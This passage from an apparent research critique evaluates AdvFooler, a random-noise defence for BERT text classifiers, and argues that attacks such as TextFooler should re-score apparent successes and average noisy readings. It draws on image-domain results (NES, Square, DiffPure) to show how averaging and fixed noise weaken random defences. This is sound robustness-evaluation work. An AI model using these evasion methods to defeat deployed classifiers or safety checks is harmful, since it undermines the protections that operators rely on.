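The larger problem is that they ran this check only after the attack had finished. When the hard-label attack has restored too many of the original words, noise sometimes still produces a wrong answer by chance, so the attack continues and ends with a text that the classifier usually gets right. Re-scoring correctly counts that text as a failure, but an attacker who re-scored during the attack could have returned to an earlier version. The 85.7% therefore measures how well AdvFooler resists an attacker who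 trusts each answer without repeating the query.

A fairer test would have the attack check each apparent success by submitting the text a few more times, and continue from the last reliable text if the success doesn't hold. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) similarly recommends examples that stay adversarial over a moderate number of random draws. This adds few queries to a score-based attack, because only apparent successes need repeats. A hard-label attack would need repeats more often, because every useful restoration is an apparent success.

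Hoang and colleagues mention no re-scoring in their main TextFooler tests, so some of the attack's successes may be chance errors. If so, the 50.1% and 49.1% understate AdvFooler's accuracy against an attacker who doesn't average and needs a text that works reliably. A fair test needs both re-scoring and averaging, since re-scoring alone favours the defence and averaging alone favours the attacker.

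### What happened to random defences for images

Researchers on image classifiers have studied averaging for longer. Athalye and colleagues used a method called expectation over transformation, in which the attacker looks for an input that fools the classifier on average over its random changes:

minimise over *x* the average over *t* of f(*t*(*x*))

Here f is the score of the correct class and *t* is one random change to the image. An attacker with access to the model averages the gradients over several draws of *t*, while an attacker without access averages the scores, as in the AdvFooler appendix.

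Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, added normally distributed noise to every image a classifier received. They tested attacks that averaged one, five or ten readings of the classifier's output. The table gives the failure rates of two of these attacks on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset. NES estimates a gradient from many small random changes, while Square alters one square patch at a time and keeps the change if it helps the attack.

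| Attack and query limit | 1 reading | 5 readings | 10 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, 10,000 queries | 76.2% | 77.5% | 78.1% |
| NES, 10,000 × number of readings | 76.2% | 70.5% | 69.1% |
| Square, 10,000 queries | 35.3% | 20.0% | 17.1% |

As in the text experiment, averaging weakens NES slightly under a fixed limit and strengthens it when the limit grows. Square benefits even under the fixed limit, probably because it needs so few queries. Without averaging, its successes took 93 queries on average, which left room to repeat each one many times, while NES needed over 2,500. Across all seven attacks in the ImageNet test, averaging under the fixed limit helped the four that needed about 300 queries or fewer per success and hurt the three that needed over 1,200. The results on CIFAR-10 were less consistent. TextFooler used about a third of its limit against AdvFooler on AG News, so it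 had little room for repeats.

Qin and colleagues also argue that a theorem limits how much averaging can help the attacker, however many readings the attacker takes. The theorem sets an upper limit on the attack's remaining error, and that limit stays above zero. But the actual error could be far below the limit, so the evidence for lasting protection has to come from the experiments.

The closest counterpart to AdvFooler is the defence by Nguyen and colleagues, which adds noise to the hidden layers of image classifiers. One of their defended networks kept 54.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against Square with 1,000 queries. When the attack averaged ten readings, accuracy fell to 37.3% with the same limit and 21.1% with 10,000 queries. A version of the network with nearly the same noise level kept 52.8% against 10,000 queries without averaging, so most of the drop came from averaging rather than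 the higher limit. The defence still gave some protection, since Square left the undefended network with less than 1% accuracy. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) found that averaging made no difference against a defence that randomly changes the input image.

Holding the noise fixed is another way to measure what the randomness contributes. Lucas and colleagues did this with DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Under attack, DiffPure kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise at every query, 67% with the same noise every time, and 83% when it alternated between only two noise patterns. Most of DiffPure's robustness therefore comes from cleaning the image, which works even when the noise is predictable.

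AdvFooler has no cleaning step, so it should do much worse in this test. If the noise were the same at every query, it would shift the scores of similar texts by similar amounts, and the attack could again measure the effect of each word. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends running this test on any random defence and then gradually restoring the randomness. On AG News, TextFooler should reduce the accuracy of AdvFooler with fixed noise to about 36.8%, the same as undefended BERT. If accuracy stayed well above that, the noise would be doing more than disrupting the search.
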